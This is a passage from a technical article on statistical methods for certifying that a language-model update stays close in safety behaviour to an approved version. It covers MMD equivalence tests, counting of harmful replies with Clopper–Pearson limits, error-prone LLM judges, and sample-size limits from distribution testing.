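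MMD(Q, P) ≤ MMD(Q, Qₙ) + MMD(Qₙ, Pₘ) + MMD(Pₘ, P).

The middle term is the biased estimate of MMD, and the outer terms are sampling errors. Let η be a value that the sum of the sampling errors exceeds with probability α, and suppose the developer certifies only if the estimate is below θ − η. If the true MMD is θ or more, the estimate can be that low only when the sampling errors add up to more than η, which happens with probability at most α.

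The developer doesn't know η, because it depends on the true distributions, but can approximate it by the *bootstrap*, which treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution:

1. Draw n replies at random, with replacement, from the n replies of the model under test, and compute the MMD between this resample and the original sample.
2. Do the same for the m replies from the reference, and add the two distances.
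3. Repeat many times, and take as η the value that only a share α of the sums exceed.
4. Certify if the estimated MMD plus η is below θ.

Unlike a permutation test, this procedure never mixes replies from the two models, so it does not assume that P = Q.

The triangle inequality allows for the worst case, in which both sampling errors push the estimate downwards by their full size. Usually they don't, so the test is cautious. For the refusal example, all the relevant probabilities follow from the normal distribution:

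| Margin | Test | Certifies if the observed gap is below | Chance of certifying a model exactly at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Two one-sided tests | 0.36 points | 4% |
| 2 points | Normal MMD test | 0.94 points | 14% |
| 2 points | Bootstrapped MMD test | Never certifies | 0% |
| 5 points | Two one-sided tests | 3.36 points | 5% |
| 5 points | Normal MMD test | 3.62 points | 8% |
| 5 points | Bootstrapped MMD test | 2.76 points | 1% |

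The normal test's type I error rate exceeds the nominal 5% even when the margin is five standard errors wide. With 5,000 replies per side and a margin of 2 points, the bootstrapped test can't certify any model, because η alone is 2.24 points. For a single rate, the two one-sided tests are better than either, so the MMD tests are worth using only when the developer wants to compare more than one or two rates.

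### Robust tests have the opposite null hypothesis

*Robust tests* also use a distance and a margin θ, so a developer could easily confuse them with equivalence tests. Their null hypothesis is that the distributions are close, MMD(P, Q) ≤ θ. Rejecting it shows that they differ by more than θ. In *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2022), for example, the tester draws an MMD ball of radius θ around each of two reference samples and decides which ball contains the distribution that new data came from. Because the balls leave room for error, neither reference has to be exactly right.

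Failing to reject a robust null hypothesis is no better evidence of closeness than failing to reject equality. Suppose the tolerance θ is 0.05, η is 0.02 and the estimated MMD is 0.04. A robust test with the same η rejects closeness only if the estimate exceeds 0.07, so it does not reject. An equivalence test certifies closeness only if the estimate is below 0.03, so it does not certify. The data are inconclusive, but a developer who ran only the robust test could report that the model had "passed" with a tolerance of 0.05. With a small enough sample, η is so large that every model passes in this sense.

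Robust tests suit monitoring. A provider that compares 100,000 replies a day with a reference would get constant alarms from an equality test, but a robust test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the change exceeds the tolerance. α limits the risk of a false alarm in a robust test, whereas in an equivalence test it limits the risk of certifying a model outside the margin.

### The simulations

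Liu and Gandy tried their tests on synthetic data and on images of handwritten digits. They repeated each experiment 100 times with α = 5%. None of the experiments involved a language model.

Several of these tests use a related distance, the *kernel Stein discrepancy* (KSD), which compares a sample with a distribution known by formula. KSD requires the gradient of the log of the probability density, which does not exist for discrete data such as text, so these versions do not carry over directly to chatbot replies. They still show how the normal and bootstrapped approaches compare, because both have the same difficulty near zero.

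In the first experiments, P and Q were normal distributions with a variance of 1 and different means. Liu and Gandy set θ to the KSD produced by a shift of 0.3 standard deviations and varied the sample size. For a model exactly at the margin, the normal test certified more than 5% of the time, while the bootstrapped test stayed within 5% even with moderate samples. For models inside the margin, the normal test had higher power, and both tests' power rose towards 1 with more data. Liu and Gandy then fixed n at 200 and set the margin to match shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The normal test's error rate exceeded 5% by the most at the small margins.

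Liu and Gandy also tried a harder case, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple neural network that defines a probability distribution) with 50 observed and 10 hidden variables. They drew 500 samples from a copy with random noise added to one set of parameters. Both tests kept their errors within bounds. Without noise, the two distributions were equal. The normal test then certified every time, and the bootstrapped test did so slightly more than 80% of the time, the power Liu and Gandy had designed it to have.

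Two experiments use the MMD versions, which a developer could apply to text embeddings. The first repeats the shifted normal distributions, and the tests differ in the same way as before. In the second, P consists of images of the digit 1, and Q replaces a share ε of them with images of the digit 3. This resembles an update that replaces a small share of a model's replies with something quite different. The normal test certified too many mixtures that lay outside the margin, which Liu and Gandy attribute to the high dimension of the images (each is a vector of 784 numbers). The bootstrapped test controlled its error rate and nearly always certified when ε was zero.

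These results support choosing the bootstrapped test over the normal one, but 100 repetitions give only a rough estimate of an error rate. If a test wrongly certifies 5 times in 100, its true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. The simulations can therefore reveal a badly inflated error rate, but they could easily fail to detect a rate of 8%.

### A guarantee at a fixed sample size

The theorems behind both tests apply as n grows without limit, for one fixed pair of distributions. Liu and Gandy call this *pointwise* control. *Uniform* control would guarantee a single sample size beyond which the error stays near α for every model outside the margin. They acknowledge that this would be more desirable, but say that most work on equivalence testing proves only pointwise control.

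The bootstrap can fail badly on a small sample. Suppose the approved version refuses every dangerous request and the update complies with 3% of them. The developer compares refusal rates with a margin of 3 points and collects 50 replies from each model. There is a 22% chance that all 50 replies from the update are refusals. The estimated MMD is then zero, and so is η, because every resample is identical to the original sample. The developer therefore certifies the update. Since the true gap equals the margin, the test should certify the update at most 5% of the time.

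Gretton and colleagues offer a way to avoid such failures. Two of their tests of equality rest on bounds that hold at every sample size and for all distributions, provided the kernel is bounded. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and n replies from each model, their bound on the biased estimate of MMD is

Pr(|estimate − MMD(P, Q)| > 4/√n + ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/4).

The right-hand side equals 5% when ε = 3.84/√n. So with at least 95% confidence,

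MMD(P, Q) ≤ estimate + 7.84/√n.

A developer who certifies only when this upper limit is below θ has at most a 5% chance of certifying a model outside the margin, whatever the two distributions are. For θ = 0.05, however, the added term alone exceeds θ until n reaches about 24,600, so the developer needs at least that many replies from each model even if the estimate is zero.

Those constants are larger than necessary. The average of n points in the kernel's space has a mean squared error of at most 1/n, so the error in the difference between two such averages has an expected length of at most √(2/n), or 1.41/√n. Replacing any single reply changes that length by at most 1.41/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity is likely to exceed its expected value when no single observation can change it much, and here it adds 2.45/√n at the 95% level. The upper limit becomes the estimate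 plus 3.86/√n, and the minimum for θ = 0.05 falls to about 6,000 replies per side.

Even identical models rarely give an estimate of zero, though. By the same argument, their estimate is below 3.86/√n in at least 95% of samples. To be 95% sure of certifying an identical model, the developer needs twice 3.86/√n to fit within the margin. This takes about 23,900 replies from each model for a margin of 0.05, and a hundred times as many for a margin of 0.005.

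The bootstrapped test needs fewer replies because it adapts to how varied they are. But the developer has to trust that the sample represents that variety, and in the example of the 50 refusals it doesn't. For a safety certificate, the finite-sample limit is more defensible when the developer can collect the extra replies it needs.

### Choosing the margin

None of these procedures supplies θ. Chen and colleagues call the threshold "heavily context-dependent" and recommend looking at the range of values that the distance can take. One of their examples shows why. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and Q moves half of the outputs by a distance r. For the kernel exp(−|z − z′|²/4), their formula, rescaled so that the weights average to one, gives

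MMD² = ½ × 2^(−d/2) × (1 − exp(−r²/8)).

In one dimension, a margin of θ = 0.2 allows half of Q's outputs to shift by about one standard deviation. In ten dimensions, the MMD can't exceed 0.125 however large r is, so the same margin would accept a shift of any size. A margin such as 0.2 or 0.05 therefore can't be interpreted unless the developer also states the kernel, the bandwidth and the representation of the replies.

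Liu and Gandy propose to derive θ from the data, as the smallest margin at which the bootstrapped test has a chosen power. The developer picks a distance θ′ at which a model should still pass, and a tolerable probability β of failing such a model. Write η(p) for the value that the summed sampling errors stay below with probability p. The proposed margin is

θ = θ′ + η(1 − α) + η(1 − β).

The triangle inequality in the other direction shows that this works. If the true MMD is at most θ′, the estimate is at most θ′ plus the sampling errors, which are below η(1 − β) with probability 1 − β. The estimate plus η(1 − α) is then below θ, so the test certifies. Liu and Gandy use θ′ = 0 and β = 20% in their experiments, so an identical model passes at least 80% of the time.

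But both η terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a developer with less data gets a wider margin. Suppose two models each give harmful replies to 1% of requests, and the kernel scores only whether both replies are harmful. With 100 replies from each model, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 5.4 percentage points, though it is rough for counts this small. With 10,000 replies from each, the margin is 0.54 points. An update that raised the harmful rate from 1% to 4% would count as equivalent in the small study and as different in the large one, although the danger to users is the same.

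A little algebra exposes a deeper problem. The test certifies when the estimate plus η(1 − α) is below θ. Substituting the formula for θ cancels η(1 − α) and leaves

estimate < θ′ + η(1 − β).

The decision no longer depends on α. With θ′ = 0, the developer certifies whenever sampling noise could explain the estimated MMD, which is equivalent to not rejecting in an equality test. Liu and Gandy prove that, for any model with a true MMD above θ′, the probability of certification tends to zero as n grows. If θ′ = 0, even a harmless change therefore eventually fails, as it would in an equality test.

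The computed θ is still useful as a description of the data, because it shows how large a difference the study could have missed. A developer can also use the formula to plan a study, by taking θ from the specification and solving for n. In the example with harmful rates of 1%, a margin of 2 percentage points requires roughly 740 replies from each model for the bootstrapped test to pass an identical update 80% of the time.

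In drug testing, a common rule allows the generic's average to differ from the original's by up to 20%. Schuirmann says that such limits are set by experts in biopharmaceutics and medicine, "not by the statistician!" Liu and Gandy also note that regulations may supply the margin in a clinical trial, and they leave a more intuitive interpretation of their θ to future work. A developer has to start with the rise in harmful replies that the safety specification permits, then work out which MMD, if any, guarantees that the rise stays within that limit.

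## What closeness in distribution says about the rate of harmful outputs

Let h(y) be 1 if the reply y is harmful and 0 otherwise. The average of h over a model's replies is the model's harmful rate, so the rise from the approved version P to the update Q is E_Q h − E_P h. MMD is the largest such difference over functions in the kernel's space with norm at most 1, so if h lies in that space, the two means of h/‖h‖ differ by at most MMD(P, Q). Multiplying by ‖h‖ gives

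|E_Q h − E_P h| ≤ ‖h‖ · MMD(P, Q).

If MMD is certified to be below θ, the harmful rate can therefore rise by at most ‖h‖θ. For example, if the approved version gives harmful replies at most 0.5% of the time and ‖h‖θ is 0.2 percentage points, the updated version gives them at most 0.7% of the time. If each of the two figures is a 95% confidence limit, the 0.7% limit holds with at least 90% confidence, because either figure could be wrong. Whether the limit on the rise is small enough to be useful depends on ‖h‖.

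### Kernels that leave the harmful rate almost unbounded

For the exact-match kernel, ‖h‖² is the number of possible harmful replies. With a million of them, the norm is 1,000, so an MMD margin of 0.05 limits the rise in the harmful rate only to 50, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 1. Suppose the approved version refuses in a million equally likely wordings, and the update complies in a million others, also equally likely. The harmful rate goes from 0 to 100%, but the MMD is √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.0014, well below the margin.

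A test that uses a Gaussian kernel on embeddings can miss a rise in harmful outputs when harmful replies resemble harmless ones. If two replies have similarity s, any function f differs between them by at most ‖f‖√(2 − 2s). Suppose "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" have similarity s = 0.999, and only the larger dose is harmful. Then h differs by 1 between them, so ‖h‖ is at least 22, and a margin of 0.05 again allows any rise in the rate of harmful outputs. If the approved version always gives the smaller dose and the update always gives the larger one, their MMD is 0.045, which is inside the margin.

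Sometimes h lies outside the function space. Functions in a Gaussian kernel's space are continuous, while h jumps from 0 to 1. If harmful and harmless replies can have arbitrarily close vectors, no finite multiple of MMD bounds the rise in the harmful-output rate. A developer could try a smooth score g that stays within c of h everywhere, which caps the rise at ‖g‖θ + 2c. But the jump forces c to be at least ½, so the cap is at least 1, which is no constraint on a rate. To get a useful cap, the developer would have to assume that both models rarely give replies near the jump, but the test was meant partly to establish how the updated model behaves there.

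The Hamming kernel excludes h for a different reason. Each of its functions adds up a separate score for the token at each position, so its values for "water: safe" and "ammonia: dangerous" must have the same sum as its values for "water: dangerous" and "ammonia: safe". If only "ammonia: safe" is harmful, h sums to 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. This is why the update in the earlier bleach example could give a harmful answer half the time and still have an MMD of zero.

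The total variation distance between two models' output distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. "The reply is harmful" is an event, so the rate of harmful replies can't rise by more than this distance from one model to the other. But samples of long text in which no reply occurs twice contain almost no information about the distance.

### A small share of harmful replies

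The inequality gives a worst case. For a more typical one, suppose the update behaves like the approved version except that a share ε of its replies come from a distribution H of harmful replies:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH.

When Q draws a share ε of its outputs from H and the rest from P, every average over Q is the same mixture of the averages over P and H. The MMD between P and Q is therefore proportional to that share: MMD(P, Q) = ε · MMD(P, H).

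A margin of θ therefore allows any harmful share up to θ/MMD(P, H). If the harmful replies look very different from normal ones, so that MMD(P, H) = 1, a margin of 0.05 allows up to 5% harmful replies. If they have the usual tone and format, and MMD(P, H) is only 0.2, the same margin allows up to 25%.

A smaller margin requires many more replies. Sampling noise in the estimated MMD is of order 1/√n when the replies are varied, so a generic kernel test begins to detect ε only when n is of order 1/ε². Suppose ε = 0.1%, MMD(P, H) = 1 and each model gives 10,000 replies. The update's sample contains about ten harmful replies, which anyone could find by reading the sample. But the true MMD is 0.001, about a tenth of the noise, so the kernel test almost never detects the difference.

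### Counting harmful replies directly

An alternative is to count harmful replies in a sample and compute an upper limit on the harmful rate. The 95% *Clopper–Pearson* upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the one observed would occur only 5% of the time. If none of n independent replies is harmful, the limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*. The 95% guarantee holds at every sample size, and the method needs no reference model.

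*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, applies the rule to safety benchmarks. Establishing an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harmful replies requires 2,995 replies, none of them harmful. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can establish a limit no lower than 0.57%, even if the model gives no harmful replies. A model with a true harmful rate of 0.1% would give no harmful replies to the 520 requests 59% of the time.

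This table compares counting with the kernel tests when MMD(P, H) = 1:

| Harmful share ε | Clean replies needed for a 95% limit of ε | Replies per model at which a generic kernel test begins to notice ε | Replies per model for the finite-sample MMD certificate with θ = ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 400 | about 24,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 10,000 | about 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1,000,000 | about 60 million |

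The last column uses the bound from the previous section and gives an identical model a 95% chance of passing. The comparison slightly favours counting, because a single harmful reply raises the number of replies needed for a limit of 0.1% to about 4,740. Counting is also valid only if the developer doesn't discard a bad run and start again. A model with a harmful rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of producing 2,995 replies with none harmful, so over twenty attempts it has a 64% chance of at least one such clean run.

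The replies have to be independent, but on benchmarks they often aren't, because many prompts are written from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. The correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when accuracy matters.

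Developers sometimes publish figures without making clear what they counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that on four of 328 prompts the model gave a reply judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out the rate per reply, which is the more relevant rate for users.

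### When the judge makes mistakes

Evaluators usually rely on another language model to count the harmful replies among thousands. Suppose this judge flags a share s of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share r of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is p, the judge flags replies at a rate of r + (s − r)p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that the raw rate from an imperfect judge is generally biased, and that evaluators typically report it without a confidence interval.

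If the judge misses some harmful replies, the upper limit on their rate is divided by the judge's sensitivity, s. Suppose people check every flagged reply, which removes false alarms, and confirm none of the flags in 2,995 replies. The rate of harmful replies that the judge would catch is then below 0.1%, and the true rate is below 0.1%/s. That limit is 0.125% if the sensitivity is 80%, and 1% if it is 10%.

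The developer also has to estimate s, using replies that people have labelled harmful. If the judge catches 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, but values down to about 80% are plausible. Setting each limit at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with 95% confidence, raises the limit on the harmful rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Developers who try several prompts for the judge and keep the best one need a further correction. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit to the share of attacks the judge misses, corrected for the number of prompts tried.

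If testing an update produces no harmful replies, the developer must take labelled examples from other models or write them to estimate the judge's sensitivity. If the update's harmful replies are subtler than these examples, the judge's real sensitivity is lower than the estimate, and no formula can fix this problem.

A test can correct for a judge's false alarms without a human checking every flag. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. Its null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above a limit L. The test converts L into the flag rate the judge would produce at that failure rate, r + (s − r)L, where r is the share of acceptable outputs the judge flags and s is the share of failures it flags. It then lowers this threshold to allow for sampling error in the flag rate and in both of the judge's error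 rates, which makes the test harder for a safe model to pass.

Suppose the limit on harmful replies is L = 1%, and the judge flags s = 90% of harmful replies and r = 5% of harmless ones. It then flags 5.85% of replies from a model exactly at the limit and 5% from a model that is never harmful. If the developer estimates r from 1,000 harmless replies, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which lowers the threshold for passing to about 4.7%. A model that is never harmful would therefore usually fail, however many of its replies the judge labels. For limits this low, having people check the flags is likely to be cheaper.

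Feng and colleagues describe their control of type I error as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem gives the error as α plus terms of unstated size that shrink with the square root of the sample sizes. The error stayed under control in their synthetic experiments, where the limit was 25%. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson limits instead.

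A developer can also build the judge's mistakes into the product. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model to check each claim as the language model writes it, and resamples those the guardrail flags. The method then calculates a high-probability upper limit on the remaining risk, but defines risk by the same guardrail's score. Harmful text that the guardrail mistakes for safe gets through the filter and also counts as safe in the certificate.

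### Putting the specification into the kernel

With the verdict kernel mentioned earlier, h has a norm of exactly 1. The MMD is then the gap between the two harmful rates, so the margin θ is a margin δ on that gap.

This kernel also removes most of the noise. When the two distributions are equal, the biased estimate of MMD² averages 2p(1 − p)/n, which is small when the harmful rate p is low. If p is near ε, the noise in the MMD is about √(2ε/n), which falls below ε once n exceeds 2/ε. A generic kernel needs an n of about 1/ε², because its noise also includes harmless variation in wording.

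A kernel can also express a more detailed specification by adding up verdicts for several kinds of harm, each with its own weight w. MMD² is then the weighted sum of the squared differences in rates, so a margin of θ on MMD caps the rise in the rate of each kind of harm at θ/√w. If θ = 0.05 and the weights are 1 for insults and 100 for weapons advice, the rate of insults may rise by at most 5 percentage points and the rate of weapons advice by at most 0.5. The weights reflect a judgement about which harms matter most, and a regulator could inspect and dispute them.

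### Testing only for a rise

MMD doesn't distinguish better from worse, so an update that halves the harmful rate could fail for being different. A *non-inferiority* test, which is one half of the two one-sided tests described earlier, avoids this. Its null hypothesis is that the update's harmful rate exceeds the approved version's by at least δ, and the developer certifies the update only if the data reject this. If both versions give harmful replies 1% of the time and δ is 1 percentage point, the test needs about 1,220 replies from each version for 80% power, using the normal approximation. Reducing δ to 0.1 percentage points requires a hundred times as many replies.

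Counting can limit a model's harmful rate without a reference, but comparing the model with a reference is useful for two reasons. First, some specifications are relative, such as the AILuminate grades that allow a multiple of a reference system's violations. Second, if the judge has the same error rates for both versions, its false alarms cancel, and the difference between the versions' flag rates is (s − r) times the difference between their harmful rates. The judge from the previous example would then flag 0.85 percentage points more replies for a 1-point rise in the harmful rate, and about 8,100 judged replies from each version would give 80% power if neither version is ever harmful. The developer still has to know s − r, but much less precisely than counting requires.

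This depends on the judge treating both versions alike. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one set of error rates for several models requires justification. Suppose the update is more polite, so the judge wrongly flags only 4% of its harmless replies, compared with 5% of the approved version's. That difference can hide a rise of more than 1 percentage point in the rate of harmful replies.

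The rate of harmful outputs can also rise gradually if each update is compared only with the version before it. If each update may be 0.5 points worse, ten updates can add 5 points without failing a test. The developer should keep comparing with the original approved version, or add a fixed limit on the rate.

### Certifiers that bound a rate

Chaudhary and colleagues' specification language, Lumos, builds each prompt by sampling from a graph whose nodes might be questions in a conversation or objects in a road scene. A Lumos program then reports a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate. The guarantee covers only the distribution of prompts defined in the program, but anyone can inspect that distribution.

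They tested two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on simulated driving scenes. Each interval comes from 200 scenes at 95% confidence:

| Share of correct answers | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Right turn, Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Braking, Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Braking, Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |

In the rain scenario, the road is always clear and the correct answer is always that a right turn is possible, so Qwen2-VL's wrong answers there are too cautious. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless present its collapse in accuracy as a critical safety failure. Llava's braking results look more dangerous, because in one scene it said there was no need to stop for a barrier straight ahead. The intervals are sound in both cases, but they bound the rate of answers that the program scores as wrong, whether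 or not those answers are harmful.

Another experiment shows how much the choice of output distribution matters. Chaudhary and colleagues used prompts designed to extract private email addresses. For each prompt, a tool called Beaver calculated bounds on the probability that the model would keep the address private, including in replies that the usual sampling settings would rarely or never produce. Averaged over ten specifications, the intervals were 39–90% for a small Llama model and 52–76% for a small Qwen model. When the researchers instead drew one reply per prompt with the default settings, the result for both models was 94–99%. Quoting only the second result would be accurate for the default settings but could mislead anyone who planned to change them.

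In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the rate of harmful replies to a single fixed prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at each token. Once the text so far is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful, so the whole probability of reaching that point counts towards the harmful rate. Adding up these probabilities for the harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound that is certain, given the safety check, rather than one that holds with 95% confidence. To find harmful branches quickly, they compare the model's internal activations with those typical of harmful replies.

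A small Llama model was asked how to make an explosive for a bomb, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful outputs, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for their probability ran from zero to about 4–5%. The tree search proved lower bounds on that probability of up to 6 in 10 million, depending on the settings. For a question about robbing a bank, it proved lower bounds of up to 1.3 in a million.

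Harmful replies like these rule out certifying the model for safety, as Nazeri and colleagues conclude, only if the specification requires a rate of zero. A probability of one in a million is compatible with a limit of 0.1%, and a lower bound on the rate can never show that a model complies. In most of their experiments, the safety check was only a short list of forbidden words, and one reply counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named an ordinary network-analysis package. Their method is most useful for refuting a claim that a model never does something, and it needs access to the model's token probabilities and activations.

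### Specifications that allow several distributions

A developer with several approved versions may accept an update that behaves like any of them, or like a mixture. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* covers this case with a *credal set*, here the set of all weighted mixtures of the approved distributions. The specification test uses part of the data to find the mixture closest to the new distribution in MMD, then runs a permutation test on the rest to see whether the two differ.

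The null hypothesis is that the new distribution belongs to the set, so a model again passes when the test does not reject. The test controls type I error only as the sample size tends to infinity. When a fixed share of the data went to estimating the weights, the simulated tests rejected true null hypotheses too often even in large samples, because errors in those estimates never became negligible. Giving the estimation stage a growing share of the data as the sample grows fixes this.

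The developer can turn the procedure into an equivalence test by choosing the mixture on one part of the data, then using fresh data to test whether the update is within θ of that mixture. If the update is at least θ away from every mixture in the set, it is at least θ away from the chosen one, so the probability of certifying it is at most α. A poor choice of mixture lowers the test's power but does not raise this probability above α.

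A credal set generated by approved versions contains mixtures of them, but not every behaviour in between. If one version is terse and another chatty, a mixture gives some terse replies and some chatty ones, not replies of medium length. Adding versions can only enlarge the set, so one flawed version admits every update that shares its flaws. A plain rate limit, such as "at most 0.1% harmful", allows far more distributions than a few approved versions can generate, so it is simpler to check such a limit by counting harmful outputs.

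### Harms that nobody has listed

Counting harmful outputs works only for harms that someone has thought of. Suppose an updated model starts recommending one brand of medicine in 20% of its answers to health questions, and no judge checks for this. Every count of known harms stays at zero. If the MMD between the original answers (P) and the brand-recommending answers (H) is 0.5, the MMD between the original and updated models on those questions is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the update should fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. A human reader can then use the witness function to find the replies that differ most.

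The developer can require an update to pass two tests, one that counts known harms against a strict limit and one that compares whole distributions with a looser margin. If each test wrongly passes an update with probability at most α, an update that breaks either requirement still has at most an α chance of certification. The comparison can catch a large, unexpected change, but it would miss the biased recommendation if that appeared in only 0.1% of answers or only in response to rare inputs.

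## How many samples certification needs, and what no sample can show

A developer might want a certificate that covers every kind of harm, including harms nobody has listed. A limit on total variation distance would provide one, because it caps how much more likely any kind of harmful reply can become. Computer scientists who study *distribution testing* have worked out how many samples such a certificate needs.

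### When acceptance supports closeness

A tester in this field draws samples and either accepts or rejects. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual requirements. To test equality, the tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if P = Q, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the distance between P and Q is θ or more. The 2/3 threshold is a convention. Running the tester 23 times on fresh samples and taking the majority verdict brings both error probabilities below 5%.

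An ordinary equality test guarantees only the first requirement. The second requires a single sample size at which every Q at distance θ or more has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. Accepting a model therefore rejects the null hypothesis that its distance is at least θ, so the tester is an equivalence test. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that one sample size works for every such Q.

Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010) built such a tester for two unknown distributions in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*. It counts *collisions*, which are pairs of identical samples. If P = Q, a reply from one model matches a reply from the other as often as two replies from the same model match. Very common replies would dominate this count, so the tester first picks them out and compares their frequencies directly, then counts collisions among the rest. If there are N possible replies,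 the number of samples it needs grows roughly as N^(2/3).

### The birthday argument

Suppose the approved version P has N possible replies, all equally likely, and the update Q gives only a randomly chosen half of them, also with equal probability. The total variation distance between P and Q is 1/2, because P gives a reply from the missing half with probability 1/2 and Q never does.

Even a tester who knows P exactly can't detect this difference in a small sample without knowing which half is missing. If no reply occurs twice, every possible list of replies is equally likely under both models. The tester can only tell the models apart by repeated replies, which are about twice as common under Q.

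A sample of n replies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and two replies from Q match with probability 2/N, so the probability of at least one repeat is below n²/N. A test's probability of rejecting Q can therefore exceed its probability of rejecting P by at most n²/N. Repeats become common only when n reaches about √N.

This is the arithmetic behind the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If all birthdays fell on the same 182 days, 17 people would be enough. An observer can learn very little from a group of ten about whether birthdays fall on 365 days or 182, because the group would have no shared birthday 88% of the time with 365 days and 78% of the time with 182.

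Language models have far more than 365 possible outputs. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the Qwen models have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, and that the recommended settings draw each token from the 20 most probable. The full vocabulary allows about 10²⁵⁹ different 50-token completions, and the recommended settings allow about 10⁶⁵. If those 10⁶⁵ completions were equally likely, repeats would become common after about 3 × 10³² draws, which would take about 10¹⁶ years at a billion replies a second. With 1,000 replies, the best possible test's probability of rejecting the halved distribution would exceed its probability of rejecting the original by less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

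Real replies are not equally likely, which reduces the number of samples needed. If the preceding text left two equally likely choices for each token, a 50-token reply would have 2⁵⁰ possible completions, or about 10¹⁵, and repeats would start at around 34 million draws. The number can fall much further if the probability is concentrated on a few outcomes. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if nearly all of it lies on s outcomes, a number of samples proportional to s is enough to learn the distribution approximately, even if the tester doesn't know s in advance. A certificate in total variation distance is therefore realistic for a model that answers multiple-choice questions or sorts messages into categories. Sampled replies alone can't provide one for free text of any length.

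### The price of tolerance

So far the tester has not had to accept an updated model unless P = Q exactly, which is almost never true. Batu and colleagues guarantee that their tester will usually accept a model that is close enough to the reference, but for a million possible replies and a margin of 10%, this guarantee covers only models within 0.0025%. The tester may reject a model at a distance of 1%, which the developer would want it to accept.

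A *tolerant* tester must accept every model within a distance θ₁ of P and reject every model at θ₂ or beyond. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost for a known P. Leaving out constants, and up to one factor of log N, the number of samples is

√N/θ₂² + (N/log N) × max(θ₁/θ₂², (θ₁/θ₂²)²).

If θ₁ is zero, only the first term remains. If θ₁ is half of θ₂, the second term takes over and the cost becomes almost proportional to N. This table shows how the cost grows with N when the margins are constant:

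| Possible replies N | Accept only equality, P known: √N | Accept only equality, P unknown: N^(2/3) | Accept near matches too: N/ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 2⁵⁰ | 34 million | 11 billion | 32 trillion |
| 20⁵⁰ | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10⁴³ | 8 × 10⁶² |

The formula also shows how the number of samples needed depends on the two distances. For a million possible replies and a known P, a tester that has to accept everything within 5% of P and reject everything beyond 10% needs about 19 times as many samples as one that has to accept only P itself. For 2⁵⁰ possible replies, it needs about 240,000 times as many.

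Tolerance requires so many more samples because the tester must judge how large a difference is, rather than reject at any sign of one. Repeated samples are a poor guide to the size of the difference. To prove their lower bound, Canonne and colleagues construct two families of distributions, one close to uniform and one far from it, whose low-order moments match. Pairs, triples and somewhat larger groups of identical samples occur about equally often in both families, so a tester that relies on them can't tell the families apart.

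Chakraborty and colleagues proved that tolerance at most squares the number of samples needed, apart from logarithmic factors, for any property that doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled. Testing whether a distribution over N outcomes is uniform comes close to that limit, since tolerance raises the number of samples from √N to N/log N.

### Why MMD needs fewer samples

The finite-sample MMD certificate described earlier needs about 24,000 replies from each model for a margin of 0.05, regardless of how many distinct replies are possible. The birthday argument does not apply because the certificate covers a weaker kind of closeness.

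In the earlier example of the uniform distribution and its random half, the two distributions differ by 1/N on each of N replies. With the exact-match kernel, MMD² is therefore 1/N and MMD is 1/√N. For any other kernel with values between 0 and 1 that the tester fixes in advance, the MMD for a randomly chosen half is typically no larger. With a margin of 0.05 and N well above 400, the developer would tend to certify the update even though half of the approved replies have disappeared.

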